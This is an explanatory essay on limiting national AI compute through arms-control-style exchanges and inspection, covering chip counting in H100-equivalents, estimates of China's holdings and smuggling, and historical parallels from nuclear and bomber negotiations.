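# Limiting AI compute by exchange and inspection when total holdings cannot be observed

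## What a compute cap limits and why the total is hard to see

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that a state may hold or use for artificial intelligence. This computing power, or "compute", trains and runs AI systems, and in practice it depends on how many specialised chips a state has and how much each can do in a given time. No two states currently have a compute cap. The idea comes from arms control, in which each rival gives up something it would rather keep on condition that the other does the same. Lamberth and Scharre describe several kinds of agreement in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Some treaties, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, try to stop a technology from spreading. Others, such as New START between the United States and Russia, let both sides have the weapon but limit how many. A compute cap is of the second kind. Both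 sides would keep using AI chips up to a numerical limit, so somebody has to be able to count how much compute each side has.

### Chips, FLOP and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip does thousands of simple operations at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions more or less one after another. This suits AI models, which need the same few operations, mostly multiplying and adding, repeated across enormous tables of numbers. Developers use these chips both to train models and to run them. In training, a program feeds a model vast amounts of text or other data and, after each batch, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Running the finished model, called inference, uses those weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference takes chips for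 as long as people use the model, and running more copies at once takes more chips.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a chip. Frontier training runs use so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that these totals have doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

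The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, brought out in 2022. Its top speed, in a number format common in training, is close to 10^15 FLOP a second. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of that, since the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. On those round figures a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 86{,}400}\approx 2.9\ \text{million chip-days},$$

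where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is 29,000 H100s working for 100 days, or 200,000 of them working for about two weeks.

States own many models of chip, so a cap needs a common unit. The H100-equivalent measures every chip against Nvidia's H100, so a chip that does twice as much arithmetic per second counts as two. But Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, moves data in and out of its memory about 1.4 times as fast, which helps a good deal in running large models. A million H200s therefore count as a million H100-equivalents if the measure is arithmetic speed, but about 1.4 million if it is memory speed. Unless the agreement specifies the measure, two negotiators could agree on a figure and still be about 40% apart on what it permits.

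### Copying a model, building a chip

AI software, including model weights and code, is easy to copy, but compute is not. A model's weights are a file, and a trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file has a complete model, and the original owner loses only exclusivity. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has only a limited ability to control or withdraw them.

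Each additional chip, by contrast, has to be manufactured, and very few factories can do the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The Board argues for verifying compute largely because chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld, while data and algorithms easily cross borders.

A cap on chips does little to stop models from spreading, but a stolen model still needs chips to run. The cap therefore limits how many copies a party can run and how fast it can train new models, although copied weights and better algorithms let it do more with each permitted chip.

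### Declaration, inspection and verification

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) use "verifiability" to mean the extent to which states can determine whether other states comply, and they argue that an agreement's political prospects can depend on it.

A declaration is a party's own report of what it has. The baseline declaration is the first full one, and both sides check later changes against it. An inspection is a visit by the other side, or by a body that both accept, to check whether what is there matches the declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both provide for inspections. Visits to declared sites can show that a declaration is correct, for instance that a hall holds the 40,000 chips listed, but no number of such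 visits can show that it is complete.

Suppose State A declares 10 million H100-equivalents and hides none, while State B declares 4 million and hides another 200,000. If each state inspected every data centre on the other's list and counted every chip, neither would find a discrepancy. State A's figure for State B's total would still be 200,000 too low, and the inspections would not show which state was hiding chips.

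This limits how far some encouraging results apply. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme they describe would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a jointly verified facility for confidential computations. Such hardware works in buildings that both sides know about, so it would not cover State B's 0.2 million chips, which are somewhere else.

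### Three things a cap may limit

How much hidden chips matter depends on what the cap limits. Proposals for limiting compute refer to at least three different quantities, which place very different demands on inspectors.

A cap on chips held limits the stock itself. Suppose the invented states agree to hold no more than 3 million H100-equivalents each. Nobody can confirm that a state is complying without knowing its total or at least an upper limit on it. State B could cut its declared stock to 3 million and pass every check at its declared sites while owning 3.2 million.

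A cap on a training run limits the FLOP that go into any one model. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of this sort, attaching extra duties to models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way of policing large runs in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training starts, and the company that supplies the compute confirms the notice before granting access. None of this requires a national total, but the notification scheme assumes that the supplier takes part. By the arithmetic above, State B's hidden chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, in a place where nobody files notices. Inspectors can check a run cap at declared sites without knowing the total, but to be confident that nobody broke it elsewhere, they again need an upper limit on the hidden stock.

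A per-site cap limits how many chips a state may keep in one place, say to 50,000. Inspectors need a list of large sites and a chip count at each, and large sites are hard to conceal because they need so much power and cooling. This cap is easier to check than a cap on total holdings, but it restrains less. State A could keep all 10 million of its chips in 200 lawful sites, and State B could put its hidden chips in four buildings of 50,000 without exceeding the cap. Engineers can also link separate sites by fast cable and train one model across them, at some loss of efficiency, so the agreement would have to define when two buildings count as one site.

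A cap on holdings therefore restrains the most, but it depends on the one figure that the other side cannot see. A negotiator who cannot obtain the total may cap runs or sites instead, but this mostly shifts the problem of hidden chips rather than solving it.

### Why the total stays out of sight

The first agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles, SALT I and SALT II, had no inspectors. Each side relied on its own intelligence, as Lamberth and Scharre note, and mainly on satellites. This worked because the treaties limited launchers, which satellites could find. A missile silo, for example, is a large hole with a heavy lid that takes a long time to dig, stays in place and has no other use. Warhead numbers mostly had to be inferred.

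Warheads are harder to count. A warhead fits on a lorry and can't be identified from above once it is in a bunker. Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside a warhead, is harder still, because a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb and the material has no serial number. States that want to limit either have to rely on production records and inspections, and accept a margin of error.

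Chips are much more like warheads and fissile material than like silos. A bare H100 module is about the size of a hand. State B's 0.2 million chips would fill 25,000 eight-chip servers, and one large warehouse could hold them all, crated and switched off. Chips are easier to find when in use, because each H100 can draw 700 watts. At full load, State B's chips would draw 140 megawatts, not counting cooling. A satellite may detect a building that uses that much power, but it will not show how many chips are inside or whether the building serves an AI laboratory or a bank.

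A government owns its warheads and knows how many it has, but most AI chips belong to private companies, which buy, resell and scrap them for commercial reasons. A government that wanted to declare its country's chips honestly would first have to find out how many there were. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states find it harder to keep rules they might break by accident, and a chip declaration could easily be wrong by accident. A discrepancy of 200,000 chips could come from a hidden stock or from bad bookkeeping, and the two would look the same to outsiders.

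Resale also makes chips harder to trace. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it smuggled some of them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling may have occurred and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reported. A rival's intelligence service will have trouble finding chips that even their manufacturer cannot trace.

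Even the legal chip trade can only be estimated roughly. Khaleej Times also reports that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but those chips may not all have been delivered. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could buy under licence. The approvals therefore give an upper bound on licensed sales, and they don't cover smuggled chips or those that China makes for itself.

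Companies can also rent chips in other countries. Chinese companies have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres on advanced American chips that US export rules barred them from importing, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies renting capacity abroad as a way around any check that relies on tracing shipments or locating hardware. If a firm in State B rents 100,000 chips from an owner in a third country, State B's cap would count them only if it limited use rather than holdings, and the third country may not be party to the agreement.

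Because AI chips have civilian uses, finding some undeclared ones does not prove that anyone is cheating on a cap. The chips may belong to a hospital group or a weather service, whereas an undeclared warhead is a breach whatever its purpose. The agreement therefore has to say how small a holding may go unreported. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and for that reason consider a complete ban on its military use unworkable.

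Rivals seldom show each other everything they have. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness that proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit in an arms race or a war. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees the same trade-off in AI, where even the location or capacity of a data centre may be a strategic secret. A full list of State A's data centres would help an inspector check compliance, but it would also help anyone planning sabotage.

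### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The US and China had announced no limits on compute by early December 2026. In September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both governments had confirmed a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires anyone to disclose how many chips they have.

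Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

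The dispute over chips intensified during the same weeks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing called the move "economic coercion". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

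## Estimating how many chips the other side holds

Washington and Beijing can each estimate how many chips the other holds by starting with the number it had at the beginning of a period, adding those that came in, and subtracting those that left or stopped working.

$$S_{\text{end}} = S_{\text{start}} + P + M + G - X - F - R$$

P is domestic production, M is legal imports, G is smuggled chips, X is exports, F is failed chips and R is retired chips. Every term is in H100-equivalents, so an error in converting one chip model carries into the total.

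The fullest public source on chip production is *AI Chip Sales*, a database compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch bases its estimates on chipmakers' revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident in its Amazon figures.

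Legal imports are easier to estimate, particularly when a manufacturer designs a chip for one country. Nvidia made the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, so nearly every H20 sold went to a Chinese buyer. But the estimate of China's computing power depends heavily on how H20s are converted into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by an analyst at a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed. The analyst thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

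### A worked sum for China

ChinaTalk's estimate, from April 2026, has four terms. The fourth, compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, would count only under a cap on use.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
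| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total is almost exactly what comes from adding up the four low figures and then the four high ones. That would be right if all four errors always went the same way. If they are independent, some will cancel, and the usual rule is to add the squares of the errors and take the root. On the high side, in thousands of H100-equivalents,

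$$\sqrt{110^2+893^2+196^2+774^2}\approx 1{,}203,$$

and the same sum on the low side gives about 609. The total then runs from roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. This is only a rough calculation, because the ranges are lopsided and the errors are not wholly independent. A wrong conversion factor for Nvidia's newest chips, for example, would affect both the smuggled and the rented terms.

Smuggling and rental account for about 96% of the squared error on the high side, so better information would help most there. Halving the uncertainty about smuggling would lower the top of the range by nearly 300,000, while halving the uncertainty about legal imports would hardly change the total.

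ChinaTalk's sum does not subtract chips that have burnt out. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips either, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the stock. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up 1/2.5³ of it, or about 6%. That is small compared with the other errors, but it would grow under a cap, because the fleet would age once growth stopped. Proof of disposal matters because a state could also report working chips as failures and keep them.

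ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks its supply-side figure by estimating how much compute China's AI companies would need to train their models and serve their customers. This demand-side estimate is also about 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately and compared results only at the end, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure, but not much, because the demand-side analyst describes his method as the less precise of the two, with a good deal of guesswork. The supply-side analyst is confident of his own figure only to within an order of magnitude, which is much wider than his 90% range.

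### The latest totals

The world total has grown quickly. It was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and by April ChinaTalk quoted 20 million from the same Epoch AI database. Neither gives an uncertainty range for the total. The April figure is already well out of date. According to summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and one supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

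According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Applied to the April total, those shares come to roughly 14 million for the US and 2 million for China. The Chinese figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million once rented chips located outside China are excluded. The two estimates are not independent, however, because ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI.

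More recent estimates for China are considerably higher. According to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, in October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's current compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and forecast 8.8 million in 2027, both including rented and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, implies a current total of about 6 million. In its new model, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, and the rented chips suited to training advanced models amount to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The second estimate is about 30% higher than the first, though they were made within weeks of each other and both count rented chips.

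China's industry ministry puts the country's total computing power at 1,882 exaFLOP per second, or 1.882 × 10^21 operations per second. Inc. Russia's report of this figure doesn't give the number format. The total would equal about 1.9 million H100s at 16 bits per number, a common format in training, or half as many at 8 bits, where an H100 works twice as fast. The United States publishes no national total.

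### Counting smuggled chips

The most detailed attempt to measure smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so *Diversion and resale* estimates the flow at both ends.

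On the supply side, the researchers listed every alleged diversion they could find in indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. One involves $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other the Singaporean buyer Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 unexplained. The researchers then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

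Epoch AI next scaled the result up to include undetected diversion, the step that affects the answer most. The true total is four times what investigators have found if they catch a quarter of all diversion, and ten times if they catch a tenth. It uses a median detection rate of about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a note. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the researchers drew on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). They argue that the rate should be fairly high because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The supply end alone gives a median of 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

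The market-based estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had each counted between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. For that year, the model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The researchers assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the trade and added the rest to account for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

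Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging random draws from each, giving the supply model more weight. Averaging makes the interval narrower than either model's own, which is reasonable if the models' errors are unrelated. The errors are partly related, because both models rely on many of the same press investigations and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, some of the same chips probably appear in both. So the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

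Other estimates agree reasonably well, but they rely partly on the same work. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed from the same work for its market model. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

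Epoch AI has since found less direct evidence of smuggling in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, though it could have other causes. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

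Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, to Hong Kong and China. That is a very small part of a trade that others estimate at billions of dollars.

Allegations from the autumn of 2026 may raise the estimates again. According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?*, The Information reported that a network of companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive helped move at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* converts that to about 240,000 chips, almost five times the number Epoch AI had entered for Megaspeed. No court has tested the claim, and ChinaTalk says only that Megaspeed reportedly bought chips worth that much, which would not show where they went.

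### The dispute over Huawei

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips, under the name Ascend, and does not publish how many it makes. Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis have estimated its 2025 production, and their figures differ by 50%.

Estimates of chip production differ partly because "production" can refer to different stages of manufacture. A factory first makes dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and some of them are defective. Another plant then packages the good dies with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. China is short of this memory, so dies may wait in storage for months. An analyst will therefore reach a higher figure by counting dies instead of finished chips, or by assuming fewer defects.

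Huawei also started with a stockpile. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim wrote that it had obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export rules. He put them at the equivalent of roughly 1 million H100s. A year later, ChinaTalk estimated that China had 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs, which use two, for a total of 1.9 million dies. If Heim's figure is right, at least 1.1 million dies were defective, were waiting for memory or went into chips that ChinaTalk missed. Any dies made in Chinese factories would raise that number. The good dies among the 1.1 million could become about 400,000 H100-equivalents once Huawei found memory for them.

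The dispute hardly matters for the global balance. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated all Chinese AI chip production in 2025 at between 1 and 4% of American production, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to stay below 4% of Nvidia's by computing power. The dispute matters much more for an estimate of China's own stock. ChinaTalk's total for China includes about 700,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. Probably well over half of that dates from 2025 or later, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei made only 200,000 910Bs in 2024. Even if only half does, raising that half by 50% would add 175,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of China's total.

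### Whether intelligence agencies could get within 5%

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is much more optimistic than these public estimates suggest. He thinks intelligence agencies on either side could probably get within 5% of the other's total fairly easily, and that this would be enough for a simple deal in which each side destroys part of its stock. His main reason is that he doesn't expect states to start hiding chips in earnest until quite late. Until then, he expects companies to keep normal records of the chips they buy and install, which spies can read. He also expects governments to try to show each other how many chips they have as part of the negotiation.

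Unlike a newsletter, agencies can intercept messages, recruit employees and compel their own country's companies to answer questions. The American rule of 16 November may also help them estimate how many chips are rented. It requires a data centre abroad to have a licence to give Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, and it treats a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as a possible violator.

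Even if American agencies learnt the rented and smuggled terms in the worked sum exactly, legal imports and Chinese production would still leave an error of about 8% on the high side and 12% on the low side. To reduce the error to 5%, they would also have to establish how much Huawei produces, either from inside the company or with Beijing's help.

China would face a different problem in counting American chips. It would have far more information, because Nvidia and the big cloud companies report their sales and spending to investors. But it might well distrust documents that American companies produce and the American government passes on, particularly if the talks are rushed. Honest specialists also make mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that stale data on the cloud company Oracle had inflated one of its world totals by about 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was 5% of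 the world's compute, but more than a third of the compute ChinaTalk attributes to China. An agency that estimated China's stock by subtracting everyone else's from the world total could therefore be badly wrong even with very good data.

Even if agencies can estimate holdings to within 5%, they may not detect the kind of cheating that matters. The hypothetical State B has 4.2 million H100-equivalents but declares 4 million. An estimate within 5% of the true number could fall anywhere between 3.99 and 4.41 million, so the false declaration would be within the margin of error. Greenblatt's figure may be accurate enough to choose the size of a cut, but hidden chips matter more the deeper the cut.

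### How much a state could divert in advance

Greenblatt's argument depends on states not hiding chips early. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled what happens if a state does. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, along with an estimate of how much compute China could keep for a covert project.

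The model estimates what share of the world's AI compute China could have hidden at the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' implementation of the plan's controls are competent. The group's 80% interval for this share is 0.1 to 1.4%. Its median for the covert project's compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance that the project is detected.

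The low percentages depend on assumptions about where chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog summary of the scenario, most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, up from 20 million in April 2026. A share of 0.1 to 1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million of the 2029 total, compared with 20,000 to 280,000 of the 2026 total. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

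Past smuggling suggests that the interval may be too low. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 was about 3% of world compute, more than twice the top of the AI Futures range, even though American export controls were in force. The comparison is inexact because the smugglers had about two years rather than one and faced looser controls than the plan proposes. And they had to hide the chips only from the United States and could sell them fairly openly in China, whereas a covert project would also have to hide from inspectors inside the country.

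The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they say that considerable uncertainty remains and that more work could improve the analysis a good deal. The condition "without unambiguous evidence" includes cases in which the United States has strong suspicions, so a hidden stock in this range might not be a complete secret.

### Reconstructing the production of fissile material

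Nuclear experts have faced a similar accounting problem for decades, with better records and fewer producers. Even the owner of a stock may not be able to account for all of it. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s. After subtracting everything that the country had used, lost as waste or sent abroad, the department should have had 2.8 tonnes more than it could find. It attributed most such differences to measurement and bookkeeping errors, particularly in the early years. The gap was 2.5% of the total, which would be enough for more than 450 weapons at six kilograms each.

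Outsiders can sometimes check such figures against physical evidence. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter described a method for graphite reactors, called "nuclear archaeology". The neutrons that make plutonium in the fuel also change traces of other elements in the surrounding graphite. By measuring those changes in samples from an old reactor, scientists can work out how many neutrons passed through the graphite over the reactor's life, and so how much plutonium it could have made, to within a few per cent. Enriched uranium is harder to check because enrichment leaves no comparable traces in the plant's structure. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, has put Russia's highly enriched uranium at about 680 tonnes, give or take 120. That is an uncertainty of 18%, even though Russia has had only a few enrichment plants and analysts have studied them for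 decades.

South Africa is the closest thing to a test with a cooperative state. It built six nuclear bombs, took them apart around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, but admitted to the weapons programme only in 1993. Inspectors therefore had to check whether the highly enriched uranium it had declared was all it had ever made.

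The inspectors used the same kind of calculation as the one for chips. Natural uranium contains a known fraction of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and whatever enters an enrichment plant must come out in either the enriched product or the waste. The inspectors reviewed years of operating records from the plant that made the bomb material, interviewed the staff and compared the calculated output with the uranium in store. The figures did not balance at first, but after further work with South African experts, the agency concluded in 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. It found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

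The International Atomic Energy Agency did not claim to have proved that nothing was missing. Its calculation had a margin of error, and South Africa had dismantled the bombs and destroyed many of the programme's documents before the inspectors arrived. The agency relied partly on South Africa's standing offer to let inspectors go anywhere they had reason to look. It was also checking bomb material from a single plant that had already shut down, whereas a chip inspector would have to reconstruct the output of several working factories, along with smuggled imports that were deliberately left unrecorded.

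## Choosing what to exchange and at what rate

Two states that disagree about each other's totals can still agree to each destroy a stated number of chips, because each side only has to see that number destroyed. A deal to destroy a percentage, such as half of each stock, also requires both sides to accept a figure for the total. American and Soviet negotiators argued over both kinds of deal in the 1960s, mostly about bombers, missiles and weapons uranium, and many of their objections also apply to chips.

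### Destroying equal numbers

In the summer of 1963, American officials informally suggested to the Soviet Union that the two countries destroy some of their medium bombers, the American B-47 and the Soviet Tu-16, at 30 a month for two years. According to the official history of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, both aircraft were becoming obsolete, but destroying them would still be concrete disarmament and would give both sides some experience in verification. On 19 March 1964, the United States proposed at the disarmament conference in Geneva that each country destroy the same number of these bombers.

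Three weeks later the delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt) objected that both aircraft were obsolete as weapons between great powers, and that nothing in the offer would stop either country from building better ones (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighty-Second Meeting*, 1964). He suggested treating the offer as the first step in a programme that would end bomber production and eventually scrap every bomber.

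The Soviet Union wanted to go straight to that larger programme. In July its delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, proposed that all countries stop making bombers and scrap all they had within a short period, with the strongest military powers going first. He too called bombers obsolescent but said they remained a powerful way to deliver nuclear weapons, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Meeting* (1964). The British prime minister had already told Parliament that destroying all bombers everywhere was "quite unrealistic" (Hansard, 1964), and neither proposal became an agreement.

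The United States would have given up aircraft that it valued less each year. According to *Bomber Disarmament* (1964), it had about 700 B-47s left. If each side had to give up thirty a month for two years, a total of 720, the whole fleet would have gone. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had told Congress that by 1968 bombers would deliver only a very low percentage of the force needed to destroy the Soviet Union. But the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, expected strategic bombers to remain useful for at least another five years.

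A state exchanging chips would also offer its oldest ones first. Counting in H100-equivalents keeps an old chip from counting as much as a new one. Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, does about a third as much arithmetic per second, so a state would have to destroy about three of them to match one H100. It could still lose less by giving up the A100s, because the three together draw nearly twice as much electricity as one H100 and their owner may have been planning to scrap them anyway. If the agreement measured chips by arithmetic speed, which undervalues the H20, China would probably keep its H20s and give up Huawei chips instead.

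The age of the stock limits how far a state can exploit this. In a stock that has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old provide little of the computing power, and half of it comes from chips bought in the past nine months. A state that agreed to destroy 5% could meet the target entirely with chips near the end of their useful lives. To destroy half, it would have to give up every chip more than nine months old. The objection that ended much of the interest in the bomber offer is therefore serious for a small exchange of chips but much less so for a large one.

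The other objection, about new production, is more serious. Suppose the same state destroys half its chips but keeps buying new ones as planned. Measured in years, the time *t* it needs to get back to its old total is given by

$$2.5^{t}-1=0.5,\qquad t\approx 0.44,$$

or a little over five months. The United States and the Soviet Union would have needed years to design and build a new fleet of bombers. An exchange of chips without a limit on new ones would buy a short delay, at considerable cost.

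If both sides destroy the same number of chips, the smaller holder also loses a larger share of its stock. If the invented State A and State B each destroyed 2 million H100-equivalents, State A would lose a fifth of its declared stock and State B would lose half. State B would be unlikely to accept that unless the deal gave it something else it wanted, such as access to chips it could not otherwise buy.

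### Unequal amounts and payment in other goods

By 1955 the United States had concluded that it was no longer possible to verify the complete elimination of nuclear weapons stocks, and looked instead for a way to put a rough ceiling on them. In 1956 President Eisenhower proposed that both sides stop producing fissile material for weapons and transfer some of the material in the pipeline to peaceful uses, under safeguards to check that it stayed there. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Presidents Kennedy and Johnson repeated the proposal, and Moscow consistently rejected it.

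The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* recounts that Tsarapkin asked why the Soviet Union should accept a halt when the United States had been producing the material for five years longer. His suspicion that a halt would favor the United States was well founded. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, Christian Herter, argued within the government that a halt would preserve the American lead, and Eisenhower also valued the access that inspectors would get to Soviet territory. The Soviet Union also objected that the inspections might reveal how much material it had.

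Transferring fixed amounts can deal with both complaints. The side that started earlier can give up more, and neither side has to say how much it has left. In 1966 the United States proposed that both countries transfer highly enriched uranium from weapons to peaceful uses under international safeguards. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the proposal limited but remarkable for its time.

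Negotiators can also let the two sides keep unequal amounts of one thing while setting an equal limit on another that matters more. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, a Soviet proposal in 1985 would have left the United States with 1,680 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union with 1,250, while limiting each side to 6,000 nuclear charges on those vehicles. A chip agreement could similarly let one state keep more chips for serving customers while giving both the same allowance for training.

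An unequal exchange between the invented states might require State A to destroy 5 million H100-equivalents and State B to destroy 2 million. Each amount is half of that state's declared stock, but the agreement would mention only the two amounts. Each government could decide whether the terms were fair using its own secret estimate of the other's total. If State A's intelligence service later raised its estimate for State B, State A might regret the agreement, but State B would not have broken it.

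The hard part is agreeing on the amounts. State B will ask State A to give up more because State A has the larger stock. State A will answer that State B has undeclared chips, but may be unable to support the claim without exposing a spy or an intercepted message. The two governments would still be arguing about totals, though less openly, and the agreed amounts would probably depend as much on how badly each wanted a deal as on how many chips it had.

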